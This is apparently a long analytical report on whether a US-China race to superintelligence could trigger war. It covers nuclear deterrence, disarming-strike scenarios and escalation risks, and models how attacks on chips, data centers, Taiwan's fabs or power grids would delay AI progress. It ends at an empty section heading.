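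Suppose forecasters agree on a 10% chance of a US-China war within a decade and a 20% chance that one of the two countries comes close to superintelligence in that time. If the chance of war is 8% when neither country comes close, it must be 18% when one does, because 0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 18% = 10%. If the chance is only 5% when neither comes close, it must be 30% when one does. The 10% forecast is consistent with both pairs of estimates, so it can't be used to tell which is right.

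A war that broke out during a race might not be caused by AI. If China invaded Taiwan a year before superintelligence arrived, historians could disagree about whether chips, nationalism or the Communist Party's domestic troubles mattered most. Forecasters would need to define in advance which wars count. They could include only wars that begin with an attack on an AI project, but that would exclude an invasion of Taiwan even if the race had led to it.

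Delaney's estimates have the opposite limitation: they concern AI but leave out most of what would turn a confrontation into a war. They are consistent with Burdette and Demelash's judgment that war is unlikely in absolute terms if most confrontations end before fighting starts. The estimates are most useful for locating disagreements, because two people who disagree about the 25% can find out whether they differ over China's beliefs, China's willingness to act or America's resolve.

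Games could help with the last of these if researchers ran them as experiments. They could give half the teams a president who had publicly promised to retaliate and half a president who had said nothing, then compare how often each group backed down. To reliably detect a fall in that rate from 60% to 40%, they would need about 100 games of each kind. With at least eight players per game, as in the AI Futures Project's exercise, they would have to fill at least 1,600 places. The results would still show only how players behave, and presidents might act differently.

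## Analysis of nuclear forces: whether deterrence would hold

Most of these games and forecasts assume that a country could still retaliate after a nuclear attack. If a superintelligence could remove that ability, the country that controlled it could threaten a rival without fearing retaliation, and losing the race would be as bad as the most frightened leaders expect. Specialists in nuclear forces assess this possibility by examining what an attacker would have to find, disable or intercept.

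### The two arsenals

China had about 620 nuclear warheads in January 2026, up from about 600 a year earlier, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The United States has about 3,700 in its military stockpile and deploys more than 1,700 of them, according to SIPRI figures reported in The News. Even if China passes 1,000 by 2030, it will have about a quarter as many as the United States has now, Defence Industry Europe reports.

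The United States keeps hundreds of warheads on missiles that are ready to launch, while China stores most of its warheads separately from its missiles. Kristensen and Korda think China may have deployed up to 34 warheads. China has loaded more than 100 missiles into new silos, by the Pentagon's count, and is developing a system to warn of incoming attacks.

Suppose an attacker strikes a country that has 600 warheads, and each warhead has an independent 1% chance of surviving. On average, six would survive, and the chance that none would is about 0.2% (0.99^600). To have an even chance of destroying them all, the attacker would have to cut each warhead's chance of survival to about 0.12%.

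These numbers are illustrative, and one warhead's survival may depend on whether others survive. If the 600 warheads are in 60 groups of ten, and each group either survives or is destroyed as a whole, the average number of survivors is still six, but the chance that none survives rises to 55%. The table assumes that the surviving warheads can be launched and that, where there is no missile defense, all of them reach their targets.

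| Case | Warheads that land, on average | Chance that none lands |
|---|---|---|
| 600 warheads, each with a 1% chance of surviving | 6 | 0.2% |
| 1,000 warheads, each with a 1% chance | 10 | Less than 0.01% |
| 600 warheads in groups of ten, each group with a 1% chance | 6 | 55% |
| 600 warheads, and a missile defense stops 80% of survivors | 1.2 | 30% |
| Only 34 warheads are ready to use, each with a 1% chance | 0.3 | 71% |

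A surprise attack on China might resemble the case in the last row, because China can't retaliate with a stored warhead until a crew puts it on a missile. Moving warheads out of storage in a crisis would make China's deterrent safer, but an American analyst might see it as preparation for an attack.

### Finding submarines

An attacker that missed even one missile submarine would gain little, since a single submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy many cities. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast that submarines are hard to find because the oceans are enormous and noisy and seawater blocks radar. Modern submarines are also so quiet that they have sometimes collided underwater.

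AI could help find submarines by combining many weak clues, such as faint sounds, the slight disturbance a steel hull makes in the Earth's magnetic field, and wakes that radar satellites might detect. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) adds satellites that use lasers to look below the surface, and underwater drones that would follow a submarine after a satellite had spotted it.

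The side whose submarines are being hunted can respond in many ways, such as jamming sensors or sending out drones that imitate a submarine. Chinese submarines usually stay close to home, where China's other forces can protect them. In his chapter of the RAND collection, Fearon repeats a suggestion that countries could put missile submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Qinghai, where enemy vessels can't reach them.

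However, countermeasures take time, and AI might improve submarine detection too quickly for them to keep up. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040, the field would have made a century of progress at the earlier rate. The United States would not yet have deployed the last of its 12 planned Columbia-class submarines, but submarine detection would already be 50 years beyond the level expected when that boat retires.

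The tenfold figure is an assumption, and Pruet and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a sound way to project AI's effect on science. The example concerns knowledge, but a navy that knows how to build a better sensor still has to deploy thousands of them at sea. Faster research could also help the other side make its submarines quieter.

Pimpale thinks a country with a large AI lead could meet the requirements for a disarming strike by the mid-2030s. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a radar network suitable for such a strike in 2028. But Tom Stefanick, whose research Winter-Levy cites, expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. The United States tracked Soviet submarines well at times between the 1960s and the 1980s, partly because the submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. Even then, it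 could not have destroyed the whole Soviet arsenal.

### Finding mobile missiles and hitting silos

China and Russia carry some of their missiles on trucks, which they hide in tunnels, under bridges or beneath netting. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, so better software might find many of these trucks without any new satellites. The smaller the area where a truck might be, the fewer weapons an attacker would need to cover it.

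This threat could develop faster than any threat that requires new hardware. A government might install the software within months, and Winter-Levy points out that its rival might not notice. Pruet and colleagues raise a similar worry about discoveries made inside a data center that outsiders can't observe.

The countermeasures can be quick and cheap as well. A country can hang nets over roads, build decoys or drive its launchers faster. A launcher that goes twice as fast could be anywhere in an area four times as large by the time a missile arrives. None of this requires AI as good as the attacker's. A country could also attack the satellites, but if the enemy also used them to watch for missile launches, it might think a nuclear attack was coming.

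Missile silos don't move, and attackers usually know where they are. Silos are protected by thick concrete, their large numbers and the possibility of launching their missiles before the attack lands. More accurate enemy missiles would weaken the first two protections and make a country more dependent on launching early.

A breakthrough in analyzing images would threaten China more than the United States, because China carries some of its nuclear missiles on trucks and the United States does not. The United States has more to fear from better submarine detection. According to West Point's Modern War Institute, Chinese analysts have discussed using large groups of underwater drones to follow American missile submarines through narrow waters.

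### Disrupting command systems

An attacker might not need to destroy nuclear weapons if it could block the order to fire them. Nuclear command systems include radars, satellites, bunkers, aircraft and radio links. AI could make it easier to break into the parts that use computers, blind the sensors that warn of an attack, or delay messages.

Fearon expects any such interruption to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the other side repaired its system. Governments can disconnect more of their equipment from outside networks and keep printed tables of codes. They also duplicate almost everything. Some command bunkers are 700 meters underground and might survive even a direct nuclear hit. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister telling their commanders what to do if Britain has been destroyed.

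The time an attacker would need is harder to judge here than for any other method. A country might already have hidden access to its rival's system, or it might spend years looking for a way in and find nothing. It could not fully test any access it had, because a realistic test might look like the start of a nuclear attack. The defender could also be using AI to find and repair the flaws the attacker would rely on.

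### Missile defense

A country that could shoot down every missile would not need to find the launchers. But it would have less than 30 minutes to detect the missiles, predict their paths and destroy warheads traveling at 20 times the speed of sound. AI could improve the predictions, help separate real warheads from decoys and design cheaper interceptors.

An attacker can counter missile defenses with more decoys, missiles that change course or a larger salvo. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that would avoid these defenses. Fearon adds that a desperate country could hide nuclear weapons inside its enemy's territory in advance.

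Building such a defense would also take many years. Winter-Levy says American officials have discussed spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. China would see it being built and have time to respond.

But a missile defense doesn't need to be perfect if a first strike has already destroyed most of the enemy's weapons. In the table, the chance that no weapon would land rose from 0.2% to 30% with a defense that stopped 80% of the surviving weapons. An imperfect American defense might therefore worry China even though it could never stop a full Chinese attack.

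### Mass production

Pimpale argues that disarming strikes have been unaffordable and that AI could change this. If stopping a $1 million missile takes a $10 million interceptor, the attacker has the cost advantage. That advantage would shift to the defender if AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000. The country with better AI could then afford thousands of satellites, drones and interceptors, while its rival still paid the old prices.

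This example works only if costs fall a hundredfold. Pimpale forecasts a tenfold fall by the mid-2030s, which would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile. Even a tenfold fall looks difficult. At the two space launch companies that Pimpale examines, research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all that work for nothing, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach a tenfold fall, the companies would also have to cut production costs by about 70 to 80%. Pimpale replies that much of the price of parts covers their design and testing. For example, an instrument for orienting satellites can sell for more than $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware.

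New weapons can take a long time to produce. The next American land-based missile, the Sentinel, is at least four years late and about 81% over its original budget, and the Columbia submarines are about 17 months late. Kristensen and Korda blame the Sentinel's problems on poor work by contractors and unrealistic planning. AI might help with both problems, but workers would still have to pour concrete and crews would still need training.

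### Fearon's case and its critics

Fearon thinks none of these methods would undo what he calls the nuclear revolution. Before nuclear weapons, a country usually had to defeat its enemy's army first if it wanted to destroy the enemy's cities, so the country with the larger army and economy had the advantage. Now a much weaker country can threaten its enemy's cities from the start. The United States and South Korea together have an economy about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet they have not been able to make it give up its nuclear weapons.

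Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. War between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which the bids are the risks of nuclear escalation that Schelling described. A country that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, and it may win if it cares more about the dispute. Superintelligence could give one country better drones and more productive factories and still leave its rival able to outbid it.

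Lalwani's most persuasive argument is that an attacker could not be confident that a disarming strike would succeed. Thousands of steps would have to work at once, and nobody can rehearse them against the real target. Even if a superintelligence estimated a 99% chance of success, its owner would have no good way to check the estimate. He imagines telling a president that an AI has located every Chinese weapon, and doubts that the president would risk the country on that claim. Defenders can also act in ways that no intelligence could predict, such as choosing a submarine's route by tossing a coin.

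Critics doubt that anyone can put such limits on a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues write that speculating about whether it could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Fearon anticipates this objection and compares it to a game without rules. He argues that if a superintelligence can do anything, no policy except stopping all research makes sense. His argument is a good reason not to plan around unlimited powers, but it doesn't show where the limits are.

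Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, take a position between these two. They think nuclear arsenals might remain secure against AI because the weapons are simple, scattered and not connected to networks, but they don't rule out a breakthrough. If deterrence survives, they argue, the winner of the race will not rule the world. It could win wars over places its rival would not risk nuclear war to defend. For example, an America that lost the race might be unable to oppose Chinese expansion in the South China Sea but could still deter an invasion of its own territory. If deterrence doesn't survive, the world becomes much more dangerous whoever wins.

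Deterrence depends heavily on whether AI improves faster than the threatened country can adapt. If weapons take five years to field and countermeasures take three, the deterrent holds as long as the country notices the threat within two years. If a breakthrough in software takes six months and the countermeasures still take three years, the country is exposed for two and a half years. Winter-Levy expects political and bureaucratic delays to slow an attacker even if the technology arrives overnight. Fearon's conclusion is therefore stronger for threats that require visible construction than for secret advances in intelligence analysis or cyberattacks.

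### How a mistaken fear could start a war

A country that believes it is losing its deterrent will try to protect it whether or not the belief is true. RAND researchers warned of this in *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018). They thought machines were unlikely to start a nuclear war by themselves, but worried more that AI would encourage people to take enormous risks.

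China's simplest protection would be to put more warheads on missiles and plan to launch them as soon as its sensors indicated an attack. That would reduce the chance of losing the weapons on the ground, but it would leave only minutes to check whether the warning was real. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system registered reflected sunlight as five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. An officer who had spent months hearing that American AI could disarm his country might have believed the warning.

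Leaders might also let more people order a launch, so that killing one person or cutting one link would not prevent retaliation. Goldstein and Salib suggest that the United States could do this if AI made assassination easier. But each additional person with that authority could misunderstand a situation or disobey orders.

The Soviet Union built a partly automatic retaliation system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", so that a strike on its leaders would not prevent a response. Russia reportedly still has it. North Korea said in 2022 that an attack on its command system would lead to an automatic nuclear strike. The United States and China have both promised to keep people in control, though some American analysts want their country to build a system like Russia's. Kristensen and Korda report that experts assume nuclear forces currently use AI mainly for supporting work such as maintenance,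 training and monitoring.

If these protections seem inadequate, leaders may want to use their weapons before they lose them. Suppose a government rates being struck first as a loss of 100 and striking first as a loss of 80, because its enemy would still retaliate. It would do better to strike first only if it thinks an enemy attack is more than 80% likely. If AI helped it destroy more of the enemy's weapons, reducing the loss from striking first to 30, the threshold would fall to 30%. The enemy could work this out too and would have more reason to attack early.

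AI could make a crisis more dangerous without making a perfect strike possible. Many academics think destroying 90% of an arsenal is pointless because the other 10% would still be devastating, but American policy has long favored what planners call damage limitation, on the grounds that losing two cities is much better than losing 20. So a Chinese leader can't assume that a US president would reject an imperfect strike.

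Uncertainty can also hold leaders back, especially when they think waiting is safe. A government that suspects its own systems have many hidden flaws may not trust them to carry out a complicated attack, and Fearon thinks this could make war slightly less likely. The Modern War Institute notes that widespread deception might discourage first strikes, though it could also lead countries to build more weapons and spy more aggressively.

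### From an attack on AI to nuclear use

An attack on an AI project could accidentally affect nuclear forces because civilian, conventional and nuclear systems share equipment. Armed forces use commercial data centers, some satellites and communications links serve both conventional and nuclear units, and China's DF-26 missile can carry either kind of warhead. An American strike on DF-26s to protect a base in Guam could therefore destroy nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders would have to decide within hours whether that was a mistake or the start of a campaign to disarm them.

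Either government could misread an attack that didn't touch its nuclear forces. Radar can't show what kind of warhead a missile carries, so a conventional missile flying toward a data center might look like a nuclear one. An intruder in a power company's network could be trying to shut down an AI laboratory or to cut off a command post. An attacker could announce its limited aims, but the victim would have good reason to suspect a trick.

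A country is most likely to use nuclear weapons deliberately when it is losing a war. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* reports that two prominent scholars of nuclear strategy argue that new conventional wars have increased the danger that a country will use nuclear weapons to coerce its enemy. Some of the Taiwan wargames described earlier ended in nuclear use for similar reasons.

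A war over superintelligence might make this gamble more attractive, because a country that had lost most of its data centers would keep falling behind even after a cease-fire. But if its leaders agreed with Fearon that their nuclear weapons could still protect them from conquest after they lost the race, they would have less reason to take the risk.

### China's promise not to strike first

China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances. If China kept this promise, it would not use nuclear weapons in response to a conventional attack on its AI projects, however much damage the attack did. China stores its warheads apart from its missiles, which makes the promise more believable, because a country planning a surprise attack would not normally separate them.

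China's new silos and warning system have raised doubts about its promise not to use nuclear weapons first, though both would also fit a policy of only retaliating. Kristensen and Korda think China's recent deployments are probably meant to strengthen its ability to strike back. But if China planned to fire as soon as it detected an attack, a false alarm could lead it to strike first while believing it was retaliating.

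Nobody outside China can check how its leaders would interpret their no-first-use promise in a war. The Pentagon's annual reports on China's military have said that Beijing would probably consider nuclear use if a conventional attack threatened the survival of its nuclear forces or had effects comparable to those of a nuclear strike. They also say it might do so if defeat over Taiwan endangered Communist Party rule. These are an adversary's judgments, and China rejects them. If they are right, a conventional attack that destroyed China's AI industry might also lead Beijing to consider nuclear use, because leaders who expected superintelligence to decide their country's future might see the loss as comparable to a nuclear strike.

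The United States has made no promise to avoid using nuclear weapons first. It said in its 2018 nuclear policy that it might use them after a major non-nuclear attack on its people or infrastructure. Nobody has said whether an attack on a data center would count.

### How many people would die

US atomic bombs killed about 110,000 to 210,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki by the end of 1945. Many modern warheads are several times as powerful, and most large cities today have more people than either city had then. If each of the six warheads that survived in the earlier example killed 500,000 people, 3 million would die, more than twice the number of Americans who have died in all US wars.

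A strike on nuclear forces could kill fewer people than a strike on cities. Pimpale writes that planners once expected radioactive fallout from such an attack to kill tens of millions in the target country. He cites research on missile accuracy to argue that small, very precise weapons could reduce the toll to tens of thousands. His estimate depends on nearly every weapon landing within meters of its target, and it leaves out deaths from retaliation. Leaders who believed it might be more willing to attack, since Pimpale notes that countries have been willing to start wars that killed as many people.

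Famine could kill far more people than the explosions if burning cities sent enough soot into the upper atmosphere. The soot would block sunlight for years and ruin harvests, an effect known as nuclear winter. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could kill about 360 million people directly and more than 5 billion through hunger. Most of the deaths would occur in countries that had taken no part in the war.

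Other scientists expect much less cooling. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory modeled a smaller war between India and Pakistan and found that most of the soot would stay low enough for rain to wash it out. Supporters of the nuclear winter theory replied that the model included too little material to burn. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody can safely test how a modern city would burn after a nuclear explosion.

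A nuclear war between the United States and China could range from one weapon exploded over the ocean, which might kill nobody, to hundreds used on cities, which could cause a famine even if the lower estimates of cooling are only partly right. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a weak country could threaten to cause nuclear winter by exploding a hidden stockpile in a remote place. This would probably not work as they describe, because the soot would come mainly from burning cities and a remote site would have much less to burn.

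### Why a war might stay limited, and why it might not

Fear of these consequences gives both governments a strong reason to stop early. They could confine the fighting to certain areas, avoid attacking each other's capitals and nuclear forces, and accept a cease-fire that neither liked. But if each side is confident that the other will stop in time, it may be more willing to start a conventional war. Leaders would also show less restraint if they expected to lose the race by losing the war.

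Leaders who wanted to stop the escalation would still need to talk to each other and control their own forces, and an attack on command systems would make both harder. If American hackers cut the link between Beijing and its missile units to prevent a launch, they might also prevent Chinese leaders from ordering those units to hold their fire.

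## Quantitative models: how much a war would slow AI progress

A government that attacks a rival's AI project risks war to gain time. In the inequality used earlier, p was the chance that an attack succeeds, but a successful attack might delay the rival by two months or by ten years. Two models published in 2026 estimate how far a large loss of chips would set research back. The other effects of a war are much harder to quantify.

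### Why destroying chips buys little time

Most of the AI chips a country will own in two years have not been made yet. The research organization Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025.

Suppose one country's stock also triples every year, from 1 unit today to 3 units in a year. If an attack destroys 90% of today's chips but does not affect the supply of new ones, the country regains its pre-attack stock in seven months. After a year it has 2.1 units, made up of the 0.1 that survived and the 2 it added. It would have reached that amount about four months earlier without the attack. After two years it has 8.1 units instead of 9, and is about one month behind.

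If the attacker also prevents 90% of new chips from arriving, the country has a tenth of the compute it would otherwise have had and stays about two years behind for as long as the losses continue.

If the stock grows by a factor of G each year and a share f of it survives a single attack, the lag after t years is

log(Gᵗ / (Gᵗ − 1 + f)) / log G

The growth rate matters a great deal, so the table uses a published rate and a slower, invented one. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported on October 29, 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The table applies that rate to the whole stock of chips.

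| Yearly growth | Behind after one year | Behind after two years | Behind if 90% of new chips are lost too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4 months | 1 month | 2.1 years |
| 2.5 times | 6 months | 2 months | 2.5 years |
| 1.5 times (illustrative) | 2.3 years | 1.3 years | 5.7 years |

The last column roughly agrees with a separate rule of thumb from *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, that a tenfold compute advantage is worth one to two years.

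The example's simplifications understate the effect of an attack. Destroyed chips do no work while their owner waits for replacements, so research falls further behind than the stock of chips does. At the tripling rate, the country's total computation is still almost three months behind after two years. The example also assumes that the country has the buildings and electricity that new chips need.

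### A model of strikes on compute

The more detailed of the two models applies this reasoning to the United States and China. Its target is the effective compute needed to train either a superhuman AI researcher or a superintelligence, according to benchmarks from the AI Futures Project. It then projects each country's compute using a forecast of global growth and data on who owns the largest clusters. China starts with about 14% of the world's AI compute. The model lowers this share to 9% by the date of the attack, assuming Washington will by then have partly cut off China's imports, smuggling and remote rental of chips.

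The third input is the AI Futures Project's model of software progress. In this model, more compute leads to better algorithms, because researchers use chips to run experiments and, increasingly, AI workers. The modeler removes some of the compute and measures how much later the country reaches the target.

The attacks come in three sizes. A minimal attack hits either the largest data centers or the chip supply chain, but not both. Destroying 50 to 90% of existing compute hardly changes the date of superintelligence, for the reason the worked example shows. Attacking the small number of factories that make and package advanced chips causes a peak delay nearly ten times as long, because it could remove more than 90% of new compute for years. But this works only if the attack happens before most of the chips the project needs have been made.

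A medium attack combines the two. The longest possible delay is not much longer, but the attack stays useful until later in development, because a country that has lost its existing chips depends more on new ones. In a maximal attack, the attacker destroys 90% of existing compute and then 90% of whatever the country adds each month. This causes by far the longest delays, because each further loss sets the country back more as its remaining stock shrinks. The attacker would also have to bomb a nuclear power month after month, with no obvious point at which to offer a cease-fire.

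Overall, the modeled attacks delayed superintelligence by very roughly one to five years. No attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three. The range is a rule of thumb, and some results fall outside it. A 90% loss of the leading laboratory's present and future compute, together with an attack on the supply chain, delayed superintelligence by about seven and a half years if it happened early, but by only about six months if the final training run was nearly finished.

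An attacker would delay a rival's AI progress most by acting early, when it has the least evidence that it needs to act. By the time an intelligence explosion made the danger obvious, the chips would already be installed and the AI would be improving its own algorithms. Countries that bombed nuclear programs faced the same problem, and typically delayed those programs by months to a couple of years.

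China would also find it harder than the United States to cause such a delay, because it would have to destroy more sites. If it damaged the factories that supply American companies, it would itself lose chips that it imports or smuggles.

### What the survivors could do with the remaining chips

The victim can respond by taking chips from other users and giving them to its best laboratory. In the strike model, the government gives the laboratory 90% of the surviving compute and 90% of any added later, and the laboratory stops serving customers and uses all its compute for research. This nearly offsets the effect of a medium attack. After some minimal attacks, the leading laboratory ends up with more compute than it would have had in peacetime. If a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, meant to slow the American project, frightened the US government into seizing American chips, it could therefore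 speed the project up.

Suppose a country has 100 units of compute, and its leading laboratory owns 20 of them. Serving customers takes 37% of the laboratory's share, the figure used in the model, which leaves 12.6 units for research. If an attack destroys 90 of the country's units and the government gives the laboratory nine-tenths of the remaining 10, it has 9 units for research, only 29% fewer than before. If the attack destroys half of the country's compute, the same nine-tenths share gives the laboratory 45 units, more than three times what it had for research before the attack.

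Governments would have AI compute to seize in an emergency. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and much of the world's compute lies outside the top AI laboratories. China might gain less from an emergency seizure if it had already pooled its chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* predicts that China will do this in peacetime, building enormous clusters so that at least one Chinese laboratory can nearly match American ones.

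The 90% transfer is probably optimistic. Chips scattered among dozens of surviving buildings can run experiments and AI workers, but they are hard to use together for one large training run. Companies would resist, armed forces would want some of the chips for the war, and moving or connecting the rest would take time.

A more basic assumption is that the victim keeps racing and pays whatever it takes to rebuild on schedule. A government that preferred to negotiate, or that could not borrow the money, would fall much further behind.

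### What a lasting tenfold cut would do

The second model is narrower. It estimates how much more slowly an AI company's AI would improve if the company permanently lost nine-tenths of the compute it uses for research and training.

The model measures the capability of the company's best AI by the effective compute that has gone into training it, E. This grows according to

dE/dt = T × S

where T is the amount of calculation the company can spend on training each year and S is software efficiency, meaning how much each calculation achieves compared with one in 2025. The rate of AI progress, g, is the growth rate of E, which equals T × S / E.

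Other models multiply all the calculations ever spent on training by today's software efficiency. This formula misestimates the slowdown after a sudden loss. If the analyst removes nine-tenths of all past training, the formula treats what the company's AI has learned as lost and overestimates the slowdown. If the analyst keeps the past training, the formula applies each new algorithm to training runs that finished years ago and underestimates the slowdown. In the equation above, a better algorithm improves only later training.

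When compute falls tenfold, T falls tenfold and so does the rate of progress. The rate then partly recovers, following

dg/dt = g × (h − g)

where h is the growth rate of T × S. While g is below h it rises, and it stops rising when the two are equal. Since T no longer changes after the cut, h is then simply the speed at which software improves. That speed is

(dS/dt) / S = R / S^β

where R is research effort and β measures how much harder each further improvement gets. With fewer chips for experiments, R falls by some factor r that is smaller than ten. At any given level of capability, the slowed company also has better software than it would have had otherwise, because it needed that software to get there with fewer chips. Putting these together gives the lasting slowdown, N:

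N = (r × 10^β)^(1/(1 + β))

If improvements do not get harder to find, β is near zero and N is about r. If they get harder very quickly, N approaches 10. With the invented values r = 4 and β = 1, N is the square root of 40, or about 6.3.

Simulations that sampled from the AI Futures Project's estimates of these quantities gave a median slowdown of about 6 times, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. The timing of the cut made little difference. With the other inputs at their median values, the slowdown stayed between 5.2 and about 6. In the simulations, a cut two years before AI could take over programming lowered the median to about 5. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now. Another important input, how much software progress depends on compute for experiments, is based on a poll of AI researchers.

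The model treats AI development as one continuous training run, which its author says makes the slowdown look too small. Real companies sometimes have to start a new model from scratch, and that takes far longer with a tenth of the chips. The model also cuts experiments, AI workers and training by the same proportion, though a company could do somewhat better by choosing where to cut. Finally, it compares two fixed amounts of compute. In peacetime compute would keep growing, so N understates how far a company would fall behind if its compute were cut and then frozen.

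### Comparing the two models

N multiplies the time the remaining work takes, so the delay depends on how much work is left. If twelve months of work remain and N is six, the work takes 72 months, which is a delay of 60 months.

| Time left before the cut | Delay if N = 3.5 | Delay if N = 6 | Delay if N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 30 months | 60 months | 84 months |
| 3 months | 8 months | 15 months | 21 months |
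| 1 month | 3 months | 5 months | 7 months |

The pattern is the same as in the strike model, where late attacks gain much less time. But with a year to go, the slowdown model's central estimate is five years, while the strike model's estimates never exceed three. This is probably mainly because the company never recovers its compute in the slowdown model, while the victim can rebuild after most attacks in the strike model. Making a loss of that size last would require continual bombing or an agreement that limited both countries' chips.

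The similarity between the models is only weak evidence that they are right, because both rely on the AI Futures Project's account of how software improves. If algorithmic progress depends less on experiments than that account assumes, both models overstate how much an attack would slow AI progress. If an intelligence explosion never happens, progress would depend more on steady hardware growth, and losing chips might matter more than either model implies.

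### How long a damaged data center stays closed

Both models count chips, but a data center that loses power or cooling can stop working with all its chips intact. The best-known estimate of repair time comes from *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report by Gladstone AI, which advises the American government on AI and security. Harris and Harris toured a data center with former special forces soldiers, who thought a cheap attack could destroy a key component. When asked how long the site would take to reopen, its security lead answered, "A year? Six months at least." Many important components are back-ordered for years.

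The repair estimate is one person's spoken guess about one building, and the published report is too heavily redacted for outsiders to check its reasoning. Harris and Harris say that simple additions would block the cheapest version of the attack, and that the government could use special powers to obtain parts sooner. They also warn that China makes many of the parts and might quietly delay replacements. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* quotes an outside expert, Greg Allen of CSIS, who agrees that AI companies are poorly defended against Chinese intelligence. Allen was talking about theft, so his comment doesn't support the repair estimate.

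Amazon's experience in the Gulf makes the estimate more believable. In the Iranian attack of March 2026, a strike near one facility in Bahrain damaged it without hitting it directly, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Two months later, Amazon still expected recovery in the Emirates to take several months, and 37 of its services there were listed as disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). But the damage came from more than one attack. Tom's Hardware reports that drones hit Bahrain again some weeks after the first attack, that the last known strike came in early April, and that both regions kept working in part.

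Losing one building for a year would set back a particular project much more than a country. Suppose the building holds 5% of a country's compute, and the country's total triples every year. A year after the attack, the country would be less than a week behind where it would have been. If the building instead held half of the leading project's chips, the project would fall more than seven months behind on the day of the attack and still be two months behind a year later. In the last months of a close race, that delay could change which country is ahead.

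### Losing Taiwan's chip factories

A war over Taiwan would probably cut off more new chips than any deliberate attack on AI. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, depends on machines from a few foreign suppliers and on engineers whose knowledge is hard to replace. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one estimate that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that world production of microprocessors would fall to "early 2000s levels for perhaps 15 years."

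The post's author claims no expertise on China and endorses neither figure. The first estimate looks optimistic if it means replacing TSMC's volume as well as its technology. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began large-scale production there at the end of 2024. That took more than four years in peacetime, with American subsidies and TSMC's own engineers. The second estimate seems to assume that the rest of the industry would hardly adapt.

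Suppose the supply of new chips falls by 90% for 20 months and no existing chips are lost. A country whose compute would have tripled each year ends the period with 1.5 times its starting compute instead of 6.2 times, about 15 months behind where it would have been. It stays 15 months behind if growth then resumes at the old rate.

Which country would lose more is unclear. American companies buy most of the advanced chips that Taiwan makes, but they would keep a much larger stock of chips, TSMC's Arizona factory and whatever Intel could produce. China's own factories might survive a war that was not mainly about AI, though they are still behind. China would lose the foreign chips it buys, rents or smuggles. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* says it is doubtful that China could restart TSMC's factories after an invasion, because it would struggle to win the engineers'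 cooperation. The post also raises the possibility that a settlement would give China access to Taiwanese chips or foreign chipmaking technology. AI progress might then not slow at all, and China's laboratories could come out of the crisis stronger.

### Power grids and high-altitude explosions

An attacker could also cut off the chips' electricity rather than attack the chips directly. Collins and Bronk (2025) argue that the United States has neglected the connection between AI compute and the grid that powers it. The grid also depends on steady demand from data centers. Defense.info reports warnings from grid operators that the system was never built to absorb the sudden loss of one massive facility. When a large customer disconnects, power plants briefly produce more electricity than is being used, and if operators can't correct this in time, equipment disconnects automatically to prevent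 damage. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in Virginia made about 60 data centers, which together had been drawing as much power as a large city, switch to their own backup supplies within moments. Operators kept the grid stable.

Ukraine is the best evidence of how well a power grid works under sustained attack. Russia has bombed the country's power stations and substations since October 2022, and Ukrainians have lived with long blackouts, but repair crews have kept much of the system working. A government that thought AI would determine who won a war would send its remaining electricity to data centers first. Grid damage would therefore probably delay AI progress by weeks or months, unless the attacks destroyed many of the largest transformers, which manufacturers can take years to replace.

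Exploding a nuclear weapon high above the atmosphere might do that without directly killing anyone. The explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse, which can damage electronics and drive harmful currents through long power lines. In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon about 400 kilometers above the Pacific. The explosion put out streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometers away, and damaged several satellites.

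Engineers disagree about what a similar explosion would do today. A commission that advised Congress warned of blackouts across much of the country lasting a year or more. The Electric Power Research Institute, which electricity companies fund, concluded in 2019 that a single explosion could black out a region but would probably damage few large transformers. Both had reasons to favor their conclusions, since the commission was set up to study this danger and the institute's sponsors would have to pay for protection against it. Any estimate of how a modern AI data center would fare is mostly a guess. The attacked country might also take the explosion as the start of a nuclear strike.

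### Lost money, trade and people

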